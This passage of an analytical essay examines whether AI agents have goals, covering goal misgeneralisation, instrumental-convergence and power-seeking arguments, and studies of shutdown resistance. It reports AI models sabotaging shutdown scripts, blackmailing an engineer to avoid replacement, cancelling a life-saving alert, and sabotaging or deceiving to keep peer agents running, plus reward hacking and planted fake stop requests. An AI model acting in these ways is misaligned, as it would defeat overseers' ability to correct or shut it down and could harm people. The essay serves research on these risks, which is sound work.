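They also questioned how well such agents could perform, because small errors build up when nobody corrects them. If each step of a recipe has a 98% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the cake, the chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better. Their evidence that language-model agents were far behind humans came from tests in 2025 or earlier, and they treated performance as an open question. Their main argument would apply equally to an agent that made no mistakes.

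Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make a different objection that does take memory and tools into account. They argue that people should not treat language-model agents as "normal agents" that can sustain coherent goals, because these systems inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them. Even with an external memory, the model itself keeps no state between calls, has a random element, and is sensitive to how a request is worded. These are good reasons not to trust such an agent with a company's money. They are weaker reasons to deny that it is an agent, since people can also be forgetful, inconsistent and easily swayed by wording.

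Long-term memory may create one real difficulty for the biological verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that agency can arise from a self-sustaining network of habits as well as from metabolism. Suppose an agent has a note telling it to test its code before doing anything else, and it renews the note each time it follows the advice. If the software discards notes that the agent doesn't use, the habit lasts only as long as the agent keeps practising it. (The Smallville software did something loosely similar, giving memories importance scores that helped decide which ones went into the prompt.)

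This would be an individual only in a very weak sense. The software that discards old notes belongs to someone else, and a single habit is far from the network of habits that Barandiaran and Almendros describe. But it does suggest that memory could affect individuality and normativity too. To test how far, researchers could delete a habit from an agent's notes and see whether its other habits restored it.

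### Three levels of agency

Yin and Wu (2026) propose dividing claims about artificial agency into three levels. Their theoretical article, *Generative models of living development*, is about how agency develops, and its main experimental example comes from rats raised with different kinds of human contact.

1. Agentic functionality means coordinating sensing and action autonomously, relative to internal variables or goals.
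2. Agency-like organisation also requires self-maintenance, norms, an individual history of development, and two-way interaction with the surroundings.
3. Genuine agency requires a first-person perspective or a sense of agency.

A language-model agent with tools is a reasonable candidate for the first level. For the second, Yin and Wu require more than a variable called "energy" or "pain". The variable must help maintain the system's organisation, constrain what the system does in several areas, make the system vulnerable when someone disturbs the variable, and be open to change through the system's own history. A programmer could give a chatbot a "hunger" score that makes it complain when the score is high. If resetting the score changes only the complaints, the score does not meet these requirements.

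Yin and Wu think artificial systems can reach the first two levels, but leave open whether they can reach the third. Their scheme is useful because evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for the next. Completing a long task shows functionality, but completing more of them would not show self-maintenance.

The name of the third level is less helpful because it makes experience a condition of "genuine" agency. A bacterium that meets every biological condition might still not be a genuine agent. Dung deliberately separates agency from experience, because otherwise every dispute about consciousness would also become a dispute about agency. Readers can use the first two levels without agreeing that only the third is genuine agency.

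### Why a chatbot seems like someone

People's impressions are a poor guide to whether an AI system is an agent. Dung cites research showing that superficial features, such as physical appearance, strongly influence whether people attribute mental states to AI systems. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) asks why people continue to attribute mental states to a machine even when they know they are talking to one.

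Some of the behaviour is habit, like typing "please". Macrine is more interested in people who apologise to a coding assistant for giving unclear instructions, or who feel reassured when a chatbot "listens". The usual explanation is that our ancestors could die if they missed a real agent, such as a predator, while a false alarm did little harm. Macrine adds that, throughout human evolution, sustained and responsive conversation always came from a living body. Masks, puppets and recorded voices separate some signs of agency from a body, but they still have a person behind them, whereas a chatbot can produce these signs continuously without a person.

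If Macrine is right, people's responses should depend on how many of these signs a system gives, whatever they believe about the system. Researchers could test this by telling every participant the same facts about a chatbot, then giving some of them a live conversation and others the same text as a document. The live version should produce a stronger feeling of dealing with someone, even among participants who are certain that nobody is there. Macrine's explanation is still a hypothesis, and it is less certain than the pattern it explains.

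Whether people over-attribute agency also depends on the definition. In Macrine's view, the signs of agency used to indicate self-maintenance, so treating a chatbot as an agent is a mistake. By Butlin's standard, someone who calls a language agent with memory an agent is right, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. They would still be wrong to assume that it has feelings or cares how the conversation goes.

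### The verdicts compared

The table applies each definition to a language model working in a loop with memory and tools, unless it says otherwise.

| What makes something an agent | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting over time in pursuit of an agenda, which may come from someone else (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes, while the loop is running | Its actions turn out to have no effect on what it senses later |
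| Behaviour that a goal predicts better than a mechanical rule does (Orseau and colleagues) | Usually yes | Someone finds a short mechanical rule that predicts its behaviour equally well |
| A policy that would adapt if actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes for the system together with its training; unclear for the finished model | For the system with its training, retraining in a changed environment leaves the policy the same |
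| Sensitivity to instrumental value (Butlin) | Yes with memory and self-evaluation; borderline for a basic chatbot | Its success turns out to come entirely from its designers' knowledge |
| Modelling the outcomes of alternative actions (*Agency as a functional kind*) | Probably yes | It writes out alternatives but has no working model of what they would lead to |
| A profile with goal-directedness as the minimum (Dung) | Yes, though its capacity to act for reasons is uncertain | It does not seek or maintain any state when circumstances change |
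| Self-maintenance, with norms that come from it (Barandiaran and Almendros) | No | It produces and repairs what it consists of, and has to regulate its own activity to last |
| A first-person perspective (Yin and Wu, for "genuine" agency) | Open | Adequate evidence that it has such a perspective, or that it lacks one, would settle the question |

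## The argument that AI systems will acquire goals of their own

On the self-maintenance account, a language-model agent has no goals of its own, because nothing it does keeps it in existence. People who predict that AI systems will acquire their own goals usually mean only that the systems will pursue things that neither a designer nor a user chose. They judge this by behaviour, much as Dennett did.

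People who expect AI systems to acquire goals of their own have two main arguments. One is that training can give a system a different goal from the one its developers intended. The other is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running.

### Learning the wrong goal

The argument from learning goes roughly like this:

1. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, whatever goal lies behind it.
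2. Several different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.
3. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't show that a system has learned the intended goal.
4. In new circumstances, those goals can call for different behaviour.
5. A system may therefore end up competently pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case similar to the invented robot that headed for green doors. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored. In training, it always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of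 the level.

The CoinRun agent still dodged the obstacles, so it had not lost its skill. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a system scores badly in a new environment because it competently pursues something other than what training rewarded. An agent that forgot how to jump would also score badly, but it could do less harm. To define when a system is pursuing a goal at all, they use Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the tall wall", but further experiments supported "go right".

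Another of their experiments clarifies premise 2. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and the result would have counted as a success if the researchers had wanted the agent to find yellow things.

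In CoinRun, the problem is easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that kept learning in the new levels and went for the coin without receiving any information about rewards there.

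These fixes worked because the researchers already knew which goals the training had failed to separate. The original levels varied a great deal, but this didn't help because the coin was always in the same place. The developer of a household robot would have to guess which of the many regularities in its training the robot might learn to pursue instead of the intended goal.

### Does a language model know better?

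Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely, and less extreme, as systems grow more capable and encounter more varied situations. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

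One fairly old model's answers to a few questions are weak evidence, and they may not match how it would act. People can explain why they should go to bed and still stay up. But Thorstad is right that a system that understands the intended goal has a chance of learning to pursue it, which the CoinRun agent never had.

Language models sometimes acquire tendencies that nobody wanted. Chai and Railton describe a release of ChatGPT that was meant to be more agreeable and supportive. It became increasingly sycophantic and less useful, and OpenAI withdrew it. A model that tries to please users gives much the same answers as one that tries to help them, except when the users are wrong.

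That case may not be goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned something else from it. If developers reward agreeableness and get too much of it, the mistake is in the reward itself, which is called reward mis-specification. Thorstad gives the example of an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

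The argument from learning shows that either mistake can leave a system with a goal nobody wanted, but not how far that goal will be from the intended one. "Go right" is close to "get the coin", and an agent that has learned to go right has no obvious reason to resist being switched off at the end of the level.

### Reasons to stay switched on

The other argument starts from whatever goals a system already has. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. It relies on the idea of a final goal, which is something a system pursues for its own sake:

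1. Some AI systems will have final goals and will choose effective means to them.
2. For a wide range of final goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, holds resources and keeps its present goals.
3. Most such systems will therefore have a reason to seek these things.
4. Many of them will therefore seek these things.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats two standard examples. A machine cannot fetch coffee if it has been shut down, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would expect to make fewer if an engineer changed that goal to a smaller number, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Money, electricity and computing time would help with either task, which gives both machines a reason to acquire them. A machine could have all of these reasons without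 feeling fear or being told to survive.

### Three times in four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. If it turns left, it reaches a switch that turns it off for good. If it turns right, it can settle in any one of three rooms. We know nothing about the robot's goals, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, with no ties.

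Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so being switched off is best one time in four, and turning right, which leads to the three rooms, is best the other three. With nine rooms, turning right would be best nine times in ten. Turning right is usually best because it leads to more of the possible outcomes, not because the robot dislikes being switched off.

The theorem does not need random draws, because it applies to the rearrangements of any set of rewards. For example, a robot that gets 10 for being switched off and 3, 2 and 1 for the rooms turns left. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers, and only 6 of them give the 10 to being switched off. In the other 18, the robot turns right.

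Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the rewards in any reward function are reshuffled among the states, at least as many of the resulting functions favour avoiding a given final state as favour ending up there. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They apply the result to Pac-Man, in which a player who meets a ghost stays permanently on the "game over" screen. Most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

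The result depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the system always knows which one it is in.
- Its goal consists of a reward for each state.
- It follows the best possible policy for that goal.
- It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so that rewards far away count as much as rewards now.
- Shutdown is a state that it can never leave.

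The result depends heavily on how much the robot cares about future rewards. If it has to cross a hall to reach the rooms and cares only about its next step, it compares the switch with the hall and ignores the rooms. With rewards drawn as before, it then turns right only half the time. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that holds however much a system discounts the future, but it requires a stricter match between the options on each side.

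They also define a system's power as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a robot that is off can expect 1/2, while one that can choose between two rooms can expect 2/3. They conjecture, but do not prove, that systems that care enough about the future would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad points out that power in this sense is compatible with almost any aim, including saving the whales. A system with that aim would also seek to be in a good position to achieve it.

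### Nobody draws goals from a hat

Thorstad's main objection is that we learn little about a real agent by reshuffling the values it assigns to its options. Swapping two values would make someone who would rather help an old lady across the street prefer to rob her, but her actual preference isn't mere luck. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of reshuffling the values will favour a crime, yet the person is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

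He also criticizes the counting of outcomes. Suppose engineers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of states that the system can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the switch in the corridor led to ten different dreams, there would be 13 outcomes, and the robot would turn right only 3 times in 13. By this reasoning, engineers could stop machines from avoiding the switch just by adding enough dreams.

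A defender could reply that a sophisticated robot would notice that the dreams are all similar and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it abandons the method of counting outcomes, because if ten dreams can be treated as one outcome, three rooms can be too. For most jobs that people would give a machine, what happens while it is working probably does matter more than which dream it has, but this is an assumption about the machine's goals and does not follow from the theorem.

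Tarsney defends using random goals to represent our ignorance of what a system wants. The argument from learning gives us some reason to be uncertain about a system's goals, but it doesn't leave us completely ignorant of them. For example, anyone who watched the CoinRun agent in training would have thought it more likely to want the coin than to want lava.

The argument for instrumental convergence may be stronger if goals are trained rather than random. Developers train systems to complete tasks, and a system usually has to be running to complete them, so trained goals might favour staying on more often than random ones do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also tries to avoid any assumption about how goals are distributed, by deriving the incentive from premises about persistence. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

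### Gallow's weaker effect

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligent system would have randomly drawn desires. He finds that such a system would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires from being changed, and give it more options later. He finds no general tendency to survive, acquire resources or improve itself.

The corridor example doesn't contradict this, because it is a case of the third tendency. It favours survival only because the rooms happen to be on the side where the robot stays on. Suppose instead that turning right leads to one sealed room where the robot runs for ever, and turning left leads to a desk where it can hand its work to any one of three successors before it switches off. There are again four outcomes with independent rewards, but now switching off is best three times in four. As Gallow notes in a discussion of the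 paper, a system's goal can be achieved even if the system isn't around.

He also distinguishes protecting one's desires from surviving. The tendency he found is only against changing one's desires, and a system that is destroyed loses its desires without changing them.

All three tendencies may be very weak. Gallow counts a choice as favoured if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of options. If a system has 1,000 options, an option with a probability of 0.2% counts as favoured because it is twice as likely as average, but the system will almost certainly do something else.

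Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, assuming that an agent always chooses whatever has the best expected result by its own standards. But options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. If one choice gives an agent a shipping company and another gives it a laboratory, the better choice depends on whether it wants to transport goods or do research.

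Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome it chose would do at least as well as it could in any other position. So it may be of little use for predicting what a hotel-booking program will do, but of more use for a system that could realistically take control of everything.

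### Useful things that nobody pursues

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is also weak. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In both cases, getting something useful would mean giving up too much of something else the person cares about.

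One common reply is that acquiring power would have few downsides for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. The reply is more plausible for time and effort, since a more capable system would presumably need less of both to get the same result. But greater capability wouldn't make breaking a promise less of a downside for a system that cares about keeping promises.

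Thorstad adds that even if AI systems did seek power, it would not follow that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want some money and very few want to rule the world. He thinks that an argument for catastrophe has to establish this much stronger claim, and that the leading arguments do not. (A system could still cause a good deal of trouble by protecting itself without wanting to rule anything.)

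In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks a more basic question about what it means for something to "promote" a goal. Staying on may raise the coffee machine's chance of success compared with being scrapped, but not compared with being replaced by a better machine. Whether survival promotes the goal therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with.

### Goals with an end date

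People could also try to give machines goals that provide little reason to survive. Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

An essay on the website Human Progress recommends making every goal conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues its task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Developers might also set the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown. The essay points out that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate, even though it cannot win once unplugged.

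The chess program is a poor test of whether AI systems would resist being shut down, because it has no representation of the plug and no move that would keep it plugged in. An AI agent that can read its owner's email and run commands may have both. The proposal is still good, and a system that really had such a goal would have much less reason to resist.

But writing down a limited goal doesn't guarantee that a system learns it. The reward in CoinRun was correct, yet the agent learned a different goal. A system that loses its reward whenever it resists shutdown might learn not to resist, or it might learn not to resist only when someone is watching. Both would earn the same reward if nobody tests the difference in training. The two arguments therefore support each other, because instrumental convergence is easiest to block by choosing the right goal, and the argument from learning casts doubt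 on whether developers can be sure the system has learned it.

### Drives borrowed from animals

The Human Progress essay also says that the whole argument rests on a false analogy with animals. Every animal descends from ancestors that lived long enough to reproduce, so evolution has given animals a strong drive to survive and goals that persist across situations. Animals were the only agents we knew until recently, so we expect the same drive in machines, although developers select machines for being useful and obedient. The essay cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who gives women as an example of an advanced intelligence that doesn't turn into ruthless conquistadors.

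This reply doesn't answer premise 2. The coffee machine has a reason to stay on because it can't make coffee when it is switched off, and a system with no evolutionary history could work that out. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, which depends on the structure of the environment and not on instincts. Pinker's joke is also a weak reply, because women may be less inclined to conquest but, as the author admits in a note, have no less of an instinct for self-preservation.

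The objection is stronger against premise 1. Means-end reasoning leads to self-protection only if a system has goals that last long enough, and across enough situations, for its own survival to matter. Evolution explains why animals have such goals. Defenders of the argument need another explanation for why machines would have them, and a chatbot that takes on a new character in every conversation doesn't obviously have such goals.

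Language models also complicate the contrast between machines and animals, because they learned from text written by humans, who are evolved animals. A model may imitate a human's fear of death without having any reason of its own to survive. The author accepts this possibility. In a well-known test, an AI model blackmailed a manager to avoid being replaced, which the author explains as role play. If that is right, the behaviour still came from human drives, through the training text. The author concedes that the situation would be different if AI systems had to compete and reproduce without human supervision.

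### Why developers will build long-horizon agents anyway

If the danger comes from lasting goals, developers could stick to tools that answer a question and stop. Tarsney doesn't think a highly capable system has to be an agent, but he expects people to choose to build agents because they can take over human work. The economic argument runs as follows:

1. A system that carries out long tasks on its own is worth more than one that needs instructions at each step.
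2. Developers who sell such systems will do better than those who don't.
3. To carry out long tasks, a system has to keep working towards distant results as circumstances change.
4. Developers will therefore build systems with long-lasting goals.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, adds that a good planning tool needs little more to become an agent. A user can repeatedly ask it for actions that make some result more likely, then carry them out. Once the tool is much more competent than its user, asking the user to approve each step makes the system slower and less profitable. Even if most companies do not build agents, some people will do so for fun.

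Agency can also make a system more capable. Chai and Railton report that AlphaZero played better as its developers removed human input, because it could learn from the results of its own moves. A system that only answers questions gets less of this feedback. Chai and Railton also describe a robot that keeps a household supplied with food. It would have to learn what people eat, check the cupboards, order what is missing and put it away, week after week.

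Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. The survey may overstate interest in agents, because "exploring" could mean very little and IBM sells AI to businesses. But companies already sell agents that write software, though robots are much less advanced.

Premises 1 and 2 seem strong to me only for long tasks, and the step to premise 4 needs more care. A builder may spend a year on a house and still leave when the owner ends the contract. Customers want agents that keep going when a website is down but stop when the customer presses "cancel". Companies therefore have a commercial reason to train out any resistance they can see. The economic argument does suggest that systems will increasingly meet the theorem's condition of caring about distant results. A robot that considers only its next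 step does not meet that condition.

### From means to end

Suppose an agent does resist being switched off because it has coffee to fetch. It stays on in order to fetch the coffee, so staying on is not yet an intrinsic goal in the biological sense, a goal that arises from what a system needs in order to exist. (Gallow uses "intrinsic desires" for what others call final goals, which is a different idea.)

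The experiment with the mouse on the icy floor suggests a way to test whether an agent values its survival only as a means of fetching coffee. An experimenter could arrange for a better machine to fetch the coffee sooner if the agent switches itself off, and make sure the agent has learned this. An agent that values its survival only as a means should then switch itself off. A bacterium looking for sugar is different because it needs the sugar itself, so another bacterium can't do the job in its place.

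Training can lead an agent to behave as if something useful only as a means were a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

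The same could happen with staying in operation. If a system were trained on thousands of tasks that it could finish only by continuing to run, it might learn to value running as an end in itself. It would then refuse to be replaced by the better coffee machine. This would be a final goal that nobody had assigned, but it would come from the system's training, not from its needs.

A learned goal of survival would come closest to an intrinsic one if the system also stopped engineers from training the goal away. Acting on the goal would then preserve it, much as each cigarette helps to maintain a smoker's habit. Given their view of habits, Barandiaran and colleagues might count this as the small beginning of an intrinsic goal, even in a machine that still relied on people for its chips and electricity.

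## What tests and incidents show about the goals of AI systems

If an AI system kept itself running after finishing its work, or stopped a better system from replacing it, that would be good evidence that training had given it a goal of survival. Researchers have looked for this kind of behaviour in dozens of language models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's servers and tried to deceive real people, so researchers can now compare how models act in invented situations with how they act when their actions affect the outside world.

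All this evidence concerns goals in the behavioural sense. It helps distinguish assigned goals from learned ones, and means from ends, but it can reveal little about intrinsic goals.

### A pet parrot or property rights?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented pairs in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

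They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Since a model sometimes changes its answer, each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

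No set of utilities can fit a model that prefers a parrot to a property right, the property right to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in one of every four sets of three outcomes, on average. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their own highest utility more than 60% of the time.

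Nobody gave these models a ranking of 500 outcomes, so any ranking they have is learned. Larger models also seem to value some outcomes as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible results, they valued the starting points roughly as if their worth came from the results they were likely to lead to. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

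But ranking outcomes doesn't by itself show that a model has goals, since a film critic can rank 500 films and make no effort to see the best one again. The study relies mainly on models' stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models agree with one another because their training texts overlap. A model could be reproducing a ranking it learned from human writing, with no tendency to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

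Some of the more startling results depend on a calculation that can magnify small differences. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting curves of the form U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, ten American lives equal one Japanese life when the two values of b differ by a ln 10, or about 2.3a. If a were only 0.1 and the variances were 0.5, as with the parrot, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life just 59% of the time, a slight preference despite the ten-to-one exchange rate.

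A model's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. They treat the pattern across many forced choices as more revealing. They may be right, but the forced choices didn't let the model answer that the lives count equally, and a goal that appears only under some phrasings doesn't predict much about what the model will do.

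Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. This is the direction we would expect from Gallow's argument about protecting one's desires, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. More capable models tended to give lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, while the models' moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with scale.

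### Told to stop halfway through a job

Shutdown tests examine a model's behaviour, not only its stated preferences. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains.

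News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. xAI's Grok 4 did so in 92.6% of runs. Its rate fell to 72% when the instructions said that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. When the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt, which a model receives before a conversation starts, the rate rose to 97%.

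Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that conflicting instructions explain the results, because an instruction to finish a set of problems is in effect an instruction to stay on until the end. This is a good explanation when nothing tells the model which instruction takes priority. It is weaker for Grok 4, which kept resisting shutdown in most runs even after being told which instruction took priority.

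Palisade's own researchers proposed that the models resisted shutdown because of a drive to complete the assigned task rather than a will to survive, ScienceAlert reports. That drive would still go beyond the assignment, since a model that finishes the problems after its user has said shutdown takes priority is no longer doing what the user asked. It would be a learned goal, and staying on would be a means to it. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models Palisade tested might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

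In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in less dramatic scenarios. They took recordings of 150 computing jobs, cut each off at ten different points, and added one of six messages. One was a plain request to stop. The others announced a manager's emergency halt, a scheduled shutdown, a crisis that needed the computers, a nearly exhausted budget, or the cancellation of the task. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the message's digital signature to see whether it came from an authorised operator.

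About 2% of the 63,000 responses failed to comply. The failure rate was 0.8% for software repairs, 3.6% for command-line tasks and 1.4% for conversations recorded from real developers.

Before they added the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version in which a model had no way to tell who had sent the message. They also planted requests to stop inside files and data that the models read during their work. There the right response was to carry on. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

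| Model | Failed to comply when it could check the request | Failed to comply when it could not check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
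| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with nearly every shutdown request it could verify, failed to comply with almost a quarter of those it couldn't verify, and complied with only one of the fake requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including most of the fake ones. Fable 5's behavior looks like wariness of forged messages, since a system that wanted to stay on would have had just as much reason to ignore a genuine request. So a shutdown test that gives a model no way to verify the order measures suspicion of the order as well as resistance to shutdown.

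Suspicion does not explain every failure to stop. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues used another model to label the reasons given for not stopping. About a quarter of the failures in those conversations were labeled as putting the task first, and 8% as claiming that the work was nearly finished. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which seems more like a mistake than defiance. Kimi K3 responded to the budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

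These stated reasons may not be the real ones, and Biyani and colleagues do not claim they are. About half of the failures on the software repairs came with no stated reason.

The six messages are a rough version of the coffee-machine test for whether an agent values staying on only as a means to another goal. In all three settings, resistance was lowest when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task. A system that valued running for its own sake would have had just as much reason to keep running after the cancellation. The evidence is only suggestive, because the cancellation message did not order the model to shut down, and a manager's emergency halt produced almost as little resistance in the developer conversations.

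### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known examples of apparent self-protection come from tests by Anthropic, which LawAI describes. Researchers placed 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses. They told each model that a company had bought it to work as an email agent, and gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. The model could read the company's archive and send messages.

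In one such scenario, emails implied that Claude Opus 4 would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in about 84% of runs, according to News Ghana. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the models could cancel the emergency alert. On average, they did so about 60% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so in 94% of runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the executive would then be unable to shut it down.

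Sceptics object that these settings are contrived. An email archive that contains exactly one threat and exactly one piece of blackmail material reads like the first chapter of a thriller, and most readers would know what the affair is for. News Ghana adds that the blackmail appeared when more conventional ways of avoiding replacement were unavailable. A model that has learned from a great many stories may simply continue this one in the expected direction. (Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play would lead one to expect as much.)

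*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that none of these tests shows that current systems want to survive. To act to protect itself, it argues, an agent needs only a goal, a threat to that goal, and an opportunity to respond. The Anthropic scenarios supplied all three, so at most they show self-protection as an instrumental goal. They don't clearly show even that, because a model playing the role of a cornered employee would behave the same way.

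One way to assess the objection is to test models in less dramatic scenarios. Biyani and colleagues put their requests into ordinary work, and outside judges found the tests built from real developers' conversations significantly harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmark tasks. In those conversations, the models failed to stop 1.4% of the time. The comparison with earlier tests isn't clean, since these models were newer and had no opportunity for blackmail, but it suggests that the dramatic scenarios account for a good part of the earlier results.

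### Saving another agent

An agent might also protect another system. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz named this behaviour "peer preservation". The models they tested sometimes deceived, stole data or committed sabotage to keep other models from being turned off, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

A later study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford is more useful for separating kinds of goal, because the researchers gave the agents no task to finish and asked them only to explore their surroundings. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), relying on a report by the German news site Golem.de, says that agents across 17 models sabotaged the mechanism for shutting down another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Stuttgarter Zeitung's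 *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) attributes the study to the Stuttgart scientist Hagendorff, but says that 38% of *agents* sabotaged their own shutdown. The figure needs some care, because a share of runs is not the same as a share of agents when several agents take part in each run.

The goal of finishing an assigned task cannot explain this sabotage, but role play or a learned tendency to protect partners could. The agents talked as if they were in a drama. According to the Bulgarian article *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, they spoke of a right to self-defence, and one called the shutdown attempted murder because its partner would lose data connected with its identity and memory. The researchers cautioned that this does not mean the agents were conscious.

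Etailment reports that, in variations on the experiment, sabotage was more common when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. It was less common when the target was a stranger, and much less common when the surroundings presented shutdown as routine. A ban on interfering reduced but did not end it. These results fit agents acting out a story about loyal comrades, but they would also fit a real preference, since people mind losing a colleague more than losing a stranger, and mind death more than sleep.

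Another variation is harder to reconcile with a strong goal of protecting partners. When the researchers gave the agents a task unrelated to the shutdown, the sabotage almost stopped. It rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. If a routine task is enough to stop an agent from protecting its partner, the tendency to protect partners can't be very robust. An agent with nothing to do may simply react to the most striking thing it finds.

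### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

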